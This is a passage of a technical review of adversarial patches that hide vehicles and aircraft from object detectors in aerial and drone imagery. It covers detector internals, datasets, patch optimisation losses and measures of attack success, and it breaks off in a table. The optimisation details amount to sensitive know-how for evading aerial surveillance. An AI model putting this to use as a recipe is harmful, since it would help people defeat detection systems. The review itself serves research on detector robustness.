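# Adversarial patches that hide vehicles and aircraft from detectors in drone and aerial imagery

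## Overhead object detectors and the idea of a hiding patch

An adversarial patch is a pattern of limited size, computed to make a neural network err when the pattern appears in a scene. Researchers have built such patches against face recognition, road-sign readers and pedestrian detectors. Since 2020 a smaller group has targeted software that searches drone, aeroplane and satellite images for cars, trucks and aircraft. The patch lies on a roof or wing, or on the ground nearby, and if it works, the software does not detect the vehicle or aircraft.

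A person looking at the same picture would still see the car, with a garish square on top of it. Fooling only the software is still useful because analysts are likely to rely on it to choose what they look at. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) expect drones to collect more footage than people can watch, so a detector will search it first and pass only what it finds to a human operator. The operator would then not be shown an aircraft that the detector missed.

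### From image to boxes

An object detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "plane") and a confidence score. Much of the patch research targets the YOLO family of detectors. The detection steps are easy to follow in the original version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015).

The network divides the image into a grid. Each cell detects objects whose centres fall inside it by proposing a fixed number of candidate boxes. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells and two boxes per cell, every image produces 98 candidates, whether it shows a full car park or an empty field. Each candidate consists of five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how well the box fits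 the object.

The measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together.

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Each cell also outputs the probability of each class, given that the cell contains an object. Multiplying these probabilities by a box's confidence gives the box's final score for each class.

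Later versions of YOLO separate class scores from objectness scores more cleanly. One of them is YOLOv2, the detector that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). Each candidate box in YOLOv2 has its own class scores and its own objectness score, which is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the box contains any object. Each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and produces five boxes, so an image 416 pixels square yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates.

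Nearly all of these candidates are worthless, and two filters remove them. The confidence threshold discards every candidate that scores below a set value. Non-maximal suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeating this with the remaining boxes. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran their car detector with an objectness threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.4, which are ordinary values. The newest designs can skip non-maximal suppression. Sapkota and Karkee (2026) report in *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* that the compact versions of YOLO27 can run with or without it, and that the larger ones replace the grid's candidates with a set of learned queries.

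To hide a car, a patch has to push the score of every candidate detection on it below the threshold. Several candidates usually cover the same car, and the merging step normally keeps only the one with the highest score. If the patch lowers only that candidate's score, the next-best candidate takes its place and the detector still reports the car, perhaps with a slightly worse box.

Whether a patch hides a car depends on the confidence threshold chosen for the detector. If the patched car's highest-scoring box scores 0.45, the detector misses the car at a threshold of 0.5 but reports it at 0.4. The operator can always lower the threshold, but doing so produces more false alarms.

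### The view from above

Street-level images show cars from the front, side and back, at any distance, and nearly always upright. Overhead images show mostly roofs, pointing in every direction. In *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021) found all orientations equally likely in their collection of overhead images. A patch therefore has to work at any rotation, but it can go on a roughly flat surface that always faces the camera, whereas a patch on a cardboard sign carried by a pedestrian may turn away.

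Overhead objects are also small and numerous. In Ding and colleagues' collection of aerial images, 77% of objects had boxes between 10 and 50 pixels tall, compared with 43% in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs. The average image held 159 objects, compared with 7 in COCO. The difference in object counts is exaggerated by image size, since aerial images can be 20,000 pixels on a side, but even single crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels held up to a thousand objects.

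Large aerial images do not fit into a detector's memory, so the software splits them into crops. Ding and colleagues moved a 1,024-pixel window across each image in steps of 824 pixels, ran the detector on every crop, mapped the boxes back to the full image and merged duplicates. A vehicle in the 200-pixel overlap therefore goes through the detector at least twice, with different surroundings each time, and a patch has to hide it in every crop.

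How large an object appears depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground covered by one image pixel. For a camera pointing straight down, altitude and optics fix it:

ground sample distance = altitude × width of one sensor pixel / focal length

A sensor with pixels 4 micrometres wide behind a 24-millimetre lens gives 1 cm per pixel at 60 metres and 15 cm per pixel at 900 metres. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) that the word "resolution" can be confusing because people use it both for the ground distance each pixel covers and for the number of pixels in the frame. A 4K camera flying high can capture a car in fewer pixels than a 1080p camera flying low.

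Operators usually know the altitude and the lens, so they also know the scale. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide spans 30 by 12 pixels at 15 cm per pixel, and 15 by 6 pixels at 30 cm. Doubling the ground sample distance halves the car's length and width in pixels, leaving a quarter as many pixels. The table gives pixel sizes in four kinds of imagery common in detector research, both for the car and for a sheet one metre square, which is about the largest that fits comfortably on a car roof.

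| Imagery | Ground sample distance | Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | Pixels on the car | Pixels on a 1 m² sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA, airborne images | 0.10 m | 45 × 18 | 810 | 100 |
| COWC | 0.15 m | 30 × 12 | 360 | 44 |
| xView | 0.30 m | 15 × 6 | 90 | 11 |
| DOTA, Gaofen-2 satellite | 0.81 m | 5.6 × 2.2 | 12 | 1.5 |

A patch has very little room for a pattern at satellite resolution. Eleven pixels can hold a few blotches of colour, and at a resolution of 0.81 metres the whole patch blurs into a single smudge.

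The detector also has trouble at this scale. A COWC car is smaller than one 32-pixel cell of YOLOv2's grid. Each layer that shrinks the image removes detail, and Sapkota and Karkee note that a larger network does not restore it. Small position errors also matter more for small boxes. A box shifted two pixels sideways still has an IoU of 0.71 with the 30-by-12 car, but only 0.5 with the 15-by-6 car, which is the usual borderline between a hit and a miss.

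Even recent detectors miss many small objects that carry no patch. On VisDrone, a standard set of drone images, the detector in *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) scores 55.3% out of a possible 100% in mean average precision, a summary measure of accuracy. The ordinary YOLO model it improves on scores about 39%. A detector would miss some patched cars even without the patch, so a fair test has to leave those cars out.

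### Four datasets

Most patch experiments draw their images, or the training of the detector under attack, from four public collections.

COWC (Cars Overhead with Context) contains 32,716 cars from six places in North America, Germany and New Zealand. In *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016) rescaled all of the images to 15 cm per pixel, which makes a car 24 to 48 pixels long. They marked each car with a dot, so anyone training a detector must add bounding boxes. *Small-Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images with End-to-End Edge-Enhanced GAN* (2020) gives the area of a COWC car as 240 to 960 pixels, and the 360 pixels in the table are in the lower part of that range. The dataset is still in use, for example to train a car counter described in *Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 on Travel Demand in Houston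 Area* (2026).

xView comes from WorldView-3 satellites at 30 cm per pixel and holds about a million objects in 60 classes, spread over more than 1,400 square kilometres. Small cars are its second most common class, yet when Lam, Kuzma and colleagues presented the collection in *xView* (2018), their baseline detector found them less reliably than rarer, larger things such as passenger planes on runways.

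The second version of DOTA, a dataset from Ding and colleagues, has 11,268 images and 1,793,658 objects in 18 categories, including planes, helicopters, and small and large vehicles, with bounding boxes rotated to fit each object. The images come from satellites, aircraft and Google Earth, and their ground sample distances range from 0.1 to 4.5 metres. That distance is known for only 30% of the images, so a researcher who pastes a patch into DOTA often has to size it as a fraction of the object, without knowing its width in metres.

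VisDrone contains 10,209 still images and 263 video clips, with more than 2.5 million bounding boxes in ten categories. Zhu, Wen and colleagues collected them with small drones over 14 Chinese cities and described them in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (2020). VisDrone is the least uniform of the four datasets. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) reports a median of 43 labelled objects per training image and a median object size of 34 pixels, and notes that altitude and viewing angle vary widely. The sides of many cars are visible as well as their roofs, so a patch on the roof can appear strongly foreshortened.

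### From a toaster sticker to hidden aircraft

The earliest attacks on image classifiers changed every pixel of one picture by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead confined the change to a small area, where they let pixels change by any amount, even if it was noticeable. They computed the pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in any scene, which is what makes a patch universal. They then printed it as a sticker. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana.

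They argued that a classifier must give each image one label and learns to choose the most conspicuous object, so a sufficiently conspicuous sticker determines the label. They expected a detector, which can report many objects at once, to report a toaster where the sticker lay and still find everything else. But by 2019, as Adhikari and colleagues recount, Lee and Kolter had a patch that suppressed detections of objects elsewhere in the image without touching them.

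Thys and colleagues adapted the adversarial patch to hide people from a detector. Their printed pattern, about 40 cm square, was designed to lower YOLOv2's objectness score for the person holding it. People vary far more in appearance than the stop signs used in earlier attacks on detectors. When the patch was digitally pasted over people in test photographs, the detector found 26% of them, compared with 87% when a square of random noise was pasted in the same spot. The baseline without a patch is 100% by construction, because the detector's own output served as the reference. In video footage, the printed patch seems to work if the person holds it in the right place, but the paper gives no count for this test.

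Research on adversarial patches reached overhead imagery in 2018, with an attack on a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues attacked a network that labels the use of a site in a satellite picture, such as "hospital" or "crop field". A satellite returns to the same place days or months later, when the light and vegetation have changed, and the attacker cannot recompute the patch for each pass. They therefore tested each patch on at least eight views of the same site. A pattern 50 metres on a side produced the intended wrong label in 19% of the images when they computed it from one view, and in 53% when they computed it from four. Success also increased with the number of pixels the pattern filled. The patches were very large and were tested only in software, on images with little cloud, a high sun and a camera no more than 30 degrees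 from vertical.

In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues made what they believed were the first patches for hiding objects from an aerial detector, and pasted them onto aircraft in images from the DOTA dataset. A year later, Du and colleagues printed patches for real cars and filmed the cars from a drone and a tall building.

### Altering the scene, and knowing the detector

Patches that hide vehicles and aircraft change the scene before the camera captures it, so an attacker needs access only to the target or the ground around it. An attacker could instead alter the image's pixels after capture, but that requires access to the file somewhere between the camera and the detector. Hartnett and colleagues doubt that altering pixels is much of a threat in practice, since an intruder who has got that far into a network can do more damage by simpler means.

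Testing patches with real flights is expensive. In a digital test, researchers use software to paste the patch into existing images. In a physical trial, they print it, place it in a scene and photograph it from above. Digital tests allow thousands of repetitions under controlled conditions, but the car's exact position is known and the patch's colours are not altered by a printer, sunlight, haze or a lens. Czaja and colleagues note a subtler simplification in their own method, which assigns each pixel entirely to either the patch or the scene. This matters little for a 50-metre square. But with a one-metre sheet at 30 cm per pixel, only two or three pixels in each direction lie wholly on the sheet, and the pixels around them mix the patch's colours with those of the car.

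An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and trained weights. A black-box attacker does not, and must either send the model images and learn from its outputs, or compute the patch against another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Most attacks in remote sensing have been white-box, according to *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024).

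Du and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that an operator may be running a published open-source detector, or the attacker may have reverse-engineered a closed one, and that in any case the defender ought to know the worst that can happen. This is reasonable as long as the results are read as a worst case. Adhikari and colleagues concede that whoever lays a patch on a real aircraft will seldom know which software will process the footage. Hartnett and colleagues tested patches both when the attacker knows the detector and when the attacker does not. They computed patches against four detectors and then ran all four on every photograph, so each patch was tested on the detector it was computed against and on the three others.

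The method is also easiest to follow in the white-box case. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel of the patch would affect the detector's scores, then adjust the patch and repeat the calculation until the scores fall.

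## How the pattern is computed

An attacker can compute a patch with much the same software that trains a detector, but the software adjusts the patch's colours instead of the detector's weights. Du and colleagues took this method from Thys and colleagues and adapted it to cars seen from above. Researchers still treat it as a standard attack. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a way of training aerial detectors to resist patches, describes the same method against the same detector, YOLOv3.

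### The optimisation loop

Du and colleagues first photographed the two places where they wanted to hide cars, a car park from a drone at 60 metres and a side street from the tenth floor of a building. They ran their detector on 500 training images of the car park and 780 of the street, and deleted the false alarms by hand. The remaining boxes marked where the patches should go. With this method, the attacker doesn't have to label cars and can compute the patch on footage of the place where it will be used.

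The patch for a car roof has 200 by 160 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 96,000 numbers. These numbers start at random, so the first patch looks like coloured static. In each round, the software pastes the current patch onto every detected car in a training image. Before pasting, it varies the patch's size around the true size in the scene, rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. The changes in size and angle imitate imprecise placement and printing, while the colour changes imitate printer colour errors and different light.

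The detector then processes the patched image. YOLOv3 makes predictions on three grids, from coarse to fine, with three boxes per cell. An image 256 pixels square therefore yields 4,032 candidates, each with its own objectness score. The software takes the highest of these scores, traces it back through the detector's layers to each of the 96,000 numbers, and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, the quantity that the attacker wants to reduce:

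P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P

Here P is the patch, L is the loss and η is the step size. Du and colleagues used Adam, a common optimisation algorithm that sets a separate step size for each number in the patch, based on its recent gradients. The next round uses another image and new random changes. All the cars in all the images share one patch, so a colour stays in the patch only if it helps to hide most of them.

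### The three terms of the loss

The loss that Du and colleagues reduced has one term for hiding cars and two for printing:

L(P) = max S + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

S is the set of all objectness scores in the patched image, so max S is the highest score of any box. NPS is the non-printability score, and TV is the total variation. δ and γ are the weights on these two printing terms.

Lowering only the highest score still lowers all the candidates on a car eventually, because once the top one falls below the runner-up, the next round lowers the runner-up. But this is slow. In an image of twenty patched cars, only one candidate on one car influences the patch in each round. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, computed patches for aircraft using the mean objectness of all detections instead of the maximum, and report that this made the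 optimisation faster and the patch stronger. However, the mean can fall a long way while one aircraft stays above the detection threshold.

The non-printability score measures how far the patch strays from the colours that a printer can produce:

NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖

For each pixel, the software finds the nearest colour in a list of printable colours, measures the distance between the two in red, green and blue values, and adds up these distances over the whole patch. This term discourages unprintable colours but doesn't forbid them. If a vivid green lowers the objectness score enough, the optimisation keeps it, and the printer later substitutes a duller colour.

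Total variation measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next:

TV(P) = Σ √[(p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))²]

In this formula, p(u,v) is the value of one colour channel at position (u,v), and the sum runs over all positions and all three channels. A patch of one flat colour scores zero. A patch that is half red and half blue adds to the sum only along the border, while a checkerboard of single pixels adds to it almost everywhere. Minimising the term therefore pushes the pattern towards broad blotches, which are easier to print and remain visible from further away. Both printing terms come from a 2016 attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames.

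*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used the same loss for a patch made of strips laid around a car, and varied the weight of the smoothness term. Without the term, the strips lowered the cars' objectness scores by an average of 33% in a digital test. A moderate weight lowered them by about 80%, and the heaviest weight by 47%. Woo and Lee argue that an unsmoothed patch lacks the regularity needed for physical use, but that cannot explain a poor result in a digital test. A more likely reason is that their software shrinks the patched image to 256 pixels before detection, which averages out fine noise.

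At the heaviest weight, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they lowered the scores more than twice as much as strips of random pattern, which lowered them by 21%. Some of the effect evidently comes from colour alone.

Adhikari and colleagues added a term for colourfulness to the loss for their aircraft patches, to make the patches less conspicuous to people.

### Expectation over transformation

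The random changes of size, angle and colour are an instance of a general technique called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, because patterns computed for one exact image often stopped working after a slight rotation or a change of light. They optimised the average result over a whole range of views. For a hiding patch, the best pattern P* is the one that gives the lowest average loss:

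P* = argmin E[L(A(P, x, t))]

Here x is an image from the training set, t is a random transformation, A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, and E is the average over all images and transformations. The software cannot compute that average exactly, so it draws new transformations at every step, and the random variation evens out over thousands of steps. Each transformation has to be a smooth mathematical operation so that the software can calculate how a patch pixel affects the detector's output. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated the technique with a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles.

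Patches work more reliably when their position and appearance are varied during optimisation. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) tested this on ground-level photographs, using patches meant to suppress every detection in an image. A patch kept in the centre of the image during optimisation removed 95% of detections when tested there, but only about 18% when moved by a single pixel. A patch placed at random during optimisation removed 72% across random positions. Printed patches for which only the position had been varied did not make any object disappear. When colour, contrast, angle and size were varied as well, the success rate was 56%.

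Optimising a patch over a wider range of views makes it more robust across them but less effective in any one. Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to more transformations requires a larger change to the image. A patch can already take any colour, so once its area is fixed there is little room for larger changes, and the success rate falls instead.

The range of transformations an attacker chooses reflects how they expect the camera to see the patch. Du and colleagues filmed two known places from fixed heights and varied size and angle only slightly, although they added simulated weather in some runs. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through 360 degrees. Hartnett and colleagues used random transformations for only one of their eight patches, varying its size between half and double.

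### Raising the whole training loss

Du and colleagues wrote a loss specifically for hiding objects. An attacker can instead take the loss that the detector's developers used in training and push it up. Lee and Kolter (2019) did this in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, where they looked for the patch that maximises

E[J(A(P, x, t), y)]

J is the detector's training loss and y is the correct set of boxes and classes. J rises when the detector misses an object, reports one that does not exist, draws a box badly or chooses the wrong class. After each step, Lee and Kolter clipped the colours to the range an image can contain. The earlier DPatch attack did not clip them, so its patches did not correspond to real images.

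DPatch also had a different goal, which was to lower the training loss for false labels in which the patch is the only object. With valid colours and a confidence threshold of 0.5, DPatch reduced YOLOv3's mean average precision on everyday photographs from 40.9% to 26.8%, while Lee and Kolter's patch reduced it to 7.2%. Lee and Kolter suspect that a detector can nearly match these false labels by reporting the patch while still reporting everything else. With their own loss, every grid cell that contains a real object contributes to the attack.

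Hartnett and colleagues applied the Lee-Kolter loss to overhead images, using versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them. They tracked the four parts of the detector's training loss as the patch developed. The classification part rose most, followed by the objectness part. Of the two parts that measure how well the boxes fit, one hardly changed and the other fell. In digital tests the patch worked as a decoy, attracting many false boxes to itself and often suppressing detections of real objects nearby.

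A decoy patch on a car's roof is a poor way to hide the car. Hartnett and colleagues point out that it replaces the true detection with several false ones in the same place, where an operator would still look. The training loss rises for invented objects as well as missed ones, so a patch can raise it without hiding anything. Du and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it penalizes the maximum objectness, which any confident false box would raise.

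### Lowering class scores

Another option is to lower only the score for the class "car", not the objectness score. Thys and colleagues also tested this approach on people. The detector still found 78% of them when the patch lowered the class score, 39% when it lowered the product of the class and objectness scores, and 26% when it lowered objectness alone. Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector label a person as something else. One patch that lowered the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that was not trained on the class "teddy bear".

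*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tests patches on a car and maps YOLO's output for each grid cell. Patches that targeted objectness lowered it in all the cells, and the detector reported nothing, while patches that targeted the class changed the label and left objectness intact.

Results on overhead images are less clear. Van Etten computed 24 partly transparent or opaque patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone and measured the detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections. F1 was 0.55 without patches. With patches of equal size and transparency, it fell to 0.44 for the objectness loss, 0.43 for the product and 0.49 for the class loss. In two other pairs of patches matched in the same way, the scores for the objectness loss and the product were also within 0.01 of each other.

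However, the F1 score overstates how well the class loss hides vehicles. Van Etten counted a detection as correct only if the class was right, so a van reported as a truck lowers F1 as much as a missed van. The wrong label doesn't help someone who wants to hide the van, because the detector still draws a box around it.

Some detectors, such as RetinaNet, have no separate objectness score. They rate every location for each class directly, so an attacker has to lower the vehicle score.

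### What it costs to use one pattern everywhere

A patch computed for one photograph can exploit every detail of that photograph, unlike a universal patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (September 2026) measured the difference in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*.

Shrestha and colleagues worked in a simulated city, where the software gives the camera's exact position for every frame. They imaged ten vehicles from altitudes of 20 to 60 metres and nadir angles of 0 to 70 degrees, at three times of day and in clear weather. They computed the patches on 855 near-nadir views of seven vehicles, then tested them on 2,534 views of the three they had held back, a box truck and two pickups. Three vehicles is a small test set, and views of the same vehicle are not independent evidence.

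The patches were two metres square and lay on a flat upper surface of the vehicle. The team tested them on four detectors and seven segmentation models. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so its output is a map of the areas classified as vehicles. An attack succeeded if the model found the vehicle without the patch and the IoU between the predicted and true vehicle areas fell below 0.5 with the patch.

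For segmentation, the part of the loss that attacks the model is

L = Σ ReLU(p(u) − τ) · m(u) / Σ m(u)

where p(u) is the model's probability that pixel u belongs to a vehicle, and m(u) is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The loss is therefore the average amount by which vehicle pixels exceed a threshold τ, and the optimisation spends no effort on pixels that are already below it.

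Shrestha and colleagues set stricter printability limits on the patch than Du and colleagues did. Before each test of the pattern, their software blurs detail too fine to see from the air and limits the colours to a set measured from a real printer. It also restricts the pattern to the layout of an ordinary cargo marking. An unrestricted pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable numbers, while the printable one has 1,386.

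They compared universal patches with patches computed separately for each of 24 overhead frames of the two pickups. They chose the frames without regard to whether an attack had worked on them. All the figures are for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model to which the attacker had full access.

| Patch | Vehicles missed | Vehicle pixels lost under the patch | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
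| Universal, printable | 10 of 24 (0.417) | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free colours | 14 of 24 (0.583) | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One frame, printable | 24 of 24 | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One frame, free colours | 24 of 24 | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Patches fitted to a single frame succeeded every time and erased much of the vehicle well beyond their own edges, while the universal patches acted almost only on the area they covered. The two patches with unrestricted colours give the cleaner comparison, because the printable universal patch also had to withstand simulated printing. Between these two, the loss outside the patch was 47.0% for the single-frame patch and 6.5% for the universal one. Shrestha and colleagues call the single-frame results an upper bound because they tested each patch on the same image they had computed it for, with no change of angle, size or light. Such a patch would be unusable on a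 real car, because the next frame would already be different.

A universal patch that affects only what it covers may do little more than block it from view. Across all 2,534 views, SegFormer-B0 missed 12.7% of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried the printable patch, and 8.2% when they carried a plain grey square of the same size.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar vehicles or the choice of loss could also explain the weak effect outside the patch. A universal patch removed 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside its area on the seven vehicles used to compute it and 2.2% on held-out ones, a difference too small for unfamiliar vehicles to be the main cause. They also tried other losses, including one that counted only pixels outside the patch. Patches computed with that loss removed no more of those pixels than the original patches did, and the attack's success rate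 fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

Many papers include pictures in which a small patch suppresses detections across a large area. These pictures are comparable only if the patches had to work on equally wide ranges of scenes. Du and colleagues' patches had to handle an intermediate range, since each had to work on many cars but in only one place and from one height.

In the same study, a patch computed against another segmentation model, UPerNet with a Swin-T backbone, made it miss just 0.5% of vehicles. The optimisation had failed, with the loss rising by 8% over the run, so the low figure does not show that the model is immune. The failure was partly due to the loss formula. When a model assigns a probability p to a pixel, the effect of a small change in the pixel's raw score is proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, and about 0.0003 for a typical vehicle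 pixel in this model, so the optimisation had almost no gradient to follow. Shrestha and colleagues rewrote the loss in terms of raw scores and changed how the software encodes the printable colours. The new patch made the model miss 5.9% of vehicles, against 0.3% for an unoptimised marking of the same size.

### Attribution maps

A patch could hide a vehicle by weakening the features underneath it that the model associates with vehicles, or by drawing the model's response to itself, as the decoys did. Shrestha and colleagues looked for signs of both with Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image contribute most to a model's score for a class.

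On clean images, the map for SegFormer-B0's vehicle class covered the vehicle. With the patch in place, the response weakened under the patch and did not shift towards it, with between 0% and 6% of the total inside the patch's outline. On the box truck, where the patch covered about 18% of the surface, the map hardly changed. Like the pixel counts, these maps are more consistent with the patch suppressing the vehicle response than with it drawing the response to itself.

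Both the maps and the 24-frame comparison concern a segmentation model, and the findings may not carry over to detectors. A segmentation model can mislabel the pixels under a patch and still label the rest of the car correctly, whereas a detector gives the whole car one score and reports the car only if that score passes a threshold. Shrestha and colleagues tried to make the same maps for two of their detectors, but the response lay away from the vehicle and they drew no conclusion from it. The other two detectors did not provide the scores the method needs. There was also little effect to explain, since the patches did not raise the miss rate of any of the four detectors by more than 2.6 percentage points over an unoptimised marking of the same size.

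## How success is measured

Researchers use at least five measures of how well a patch hides a vehicle. Some count missed vehicles, and others track how far the detector's scores fall. The most common measure, average precision, combines misses and false alarms. A patch can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Average precision

Average precision summarises how accurate a detector is, and many papers report how far a patch lowers it. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, explain the calculation. The researcher runs the detector on test images and keeps the boxes that score above some threshold. A box counts as a true positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds a limit, usually 0.5, and as a false positive otherwise. This gives two fractions:

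precision = true positives / all boxes kept

recall = true positives / all real objects

Lowering the threshold lets in more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that this traces, where p(r) is the precision at recall r:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes the COCO version, which also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so penalises loosely drawn boxes more heavily.

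AP is a poor measure of hiding because it depends only on how the boxes rank. Suppose a detector finds the only two cars in an image, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and reports nothing else. Its AP is 1. If a patch halves both scores, the ranking is unchanged and AP is still 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector now misses both cars. If a decoy patch instead adds three false boxes with scores of 0.95, AP drops to 0.4 or less, even though the detector still reports both cars with their original scores.

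Hartnett and colleagues saw something like the decoy case. For a detector trained on drone images of a military truck, their larger patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still drew boxes on the trucks, but false boxes scored higher. Average recall can overstate how well the detector works in use, because it counted up to 100 boxes per image, including low-scoring ones that an operator's threshold might remove. On the COWC images, the larger patch did hide the cars from the detector, reducing both mAP and average recall to almost zero.

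Adhikari and colleagues also used the curve to get a more practical measure. They assumed an operator would accept one false alarm in every five detections, or 80% precision. At that setting, the detector found none of the aircraft carrying their larger patch.

### Missed objects and lowered scores

The attack success rate counts misses directly, and leaves out any object that the detector would have missed anyway:

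attack success rate = objects found without the patch but missed with it / objects found without the patch

In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated city, for example, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in 2,286 of the unpatched views. With one of their patches in place, it missed it in 121 of those views, a success rate of 5.3% for the patch. If a model finds nothing in the clean images, the rate is undefined, and reporting it as zero would make the model look immune. This happened with a model that Shrestha and colleagues tested, which searches by text description and found no vehicles when prompted with "a vehicle seen from above".

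Du and colleagues wanted to measure the effect on the objectness score itself and introduced three measures for it. The average objectness reduction rate, or AORR, is for digital tests, where the same image exists with and without the patch:

AORR = average of (s − s′) / s over all detected cars

Here s is a car's score without the patch and s′ is the score of the best remaining box on it with the patch.

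In a physical trial, no two frames are identical, so scores cannot be paired in this way. The objectness score ratio, or OSR, compares averages from two separate videos of the same car:

OSR = average score in frames with the patch / average score in frames without it

The normalised detection rate, or NDR, does the same for detections at a chosen threshold τ:

NDR(τ) = share of patched frames with a score of at least τ / share of unpatched frames with a score of at least τ

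A strong patch gives a high AORR but a low OSR and NDR. OSR and NDR also change with any difference in lighting or camera angle between the two videos.

Four invented cars show how far these measures can diverge.

| Car | Score without patch | Score with patch | Share of score lost | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% | missed | found |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 8% | missed | found |
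| C | 0.95 | 0.55 | 42% | found | found |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 83% | missed | missed |

Car A lost half its score. If it had these scores in every frame, its OSR would be 0.5, while its NDR would be 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.4. For the four cars together, AORR is 0.46 whatever the threshold, but the attack success rate is 75% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.4. At the 0.5 threshold, car B counts as a success even though its score barely changed, and car C counts as a failure even though it lost far more of its score.

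Published results can also depend on the choice of threshold or metric. Shrestha and colleagues show three vehicles that RetinaNet detected with scores between 0.57 and 0.90 without a patch. Where the patch removed the detection, the scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, so a threshold of 0.4 would have kept every detection. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, whether simulating weather during optimisation makes a patch stronger depends on whether its effect is measured by mAP or AORR.

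A detector can draw a box on a vehicle and still be scored as having missed it. Shrestha and colleagues count a vehicle as found only if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. A box drawn tightly around a one-square-metre sheet on the roof of a 4.5-by-1.8-metre car has an IoU of 0.12 with the car. The car would count as missed, even though the box would show an operator where it is.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, digitally added patches to people in street photographs and sorted the detection failures into those with no box, those with a box on the patch and those with a box somewhere else. The detector YOLO11s had a failure rate of 86.1%, and nearly all of its failures had no box. GDINO-Tiny, which finds objects from a text description, had a failure rate of 62.1%, but it drew no box in only 8.8% of the photographs.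 Studies of overhead patches rarely make this distinction, which a single success rate doesn't show.

### Size-matched controls

Any sheet laid on a car covers part of it and makes it look less like the cars in the training images. A detector may therefore miss the car whatever is printed on the sheet. To separate this effect from that of the optimised pattern, researchers repeat the test with a size-matched control, a pattern of the same size in the same position that nobody has optimised to fool the model. The difference is the net attack success:

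net attack success = attack success rate of the patch − attack success rate of the control

The same comparison can be made with AORR and average precision. The table gives results from digital tests that used random patterns as controls. The last column shows the random pattern's effect divided by the optimised patch's effect.

| Test | Measure | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch | Random as share of optimised |
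|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft, larger patch | AP | 100% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 51% |
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft, smaller patch | AP | 100% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 10% |
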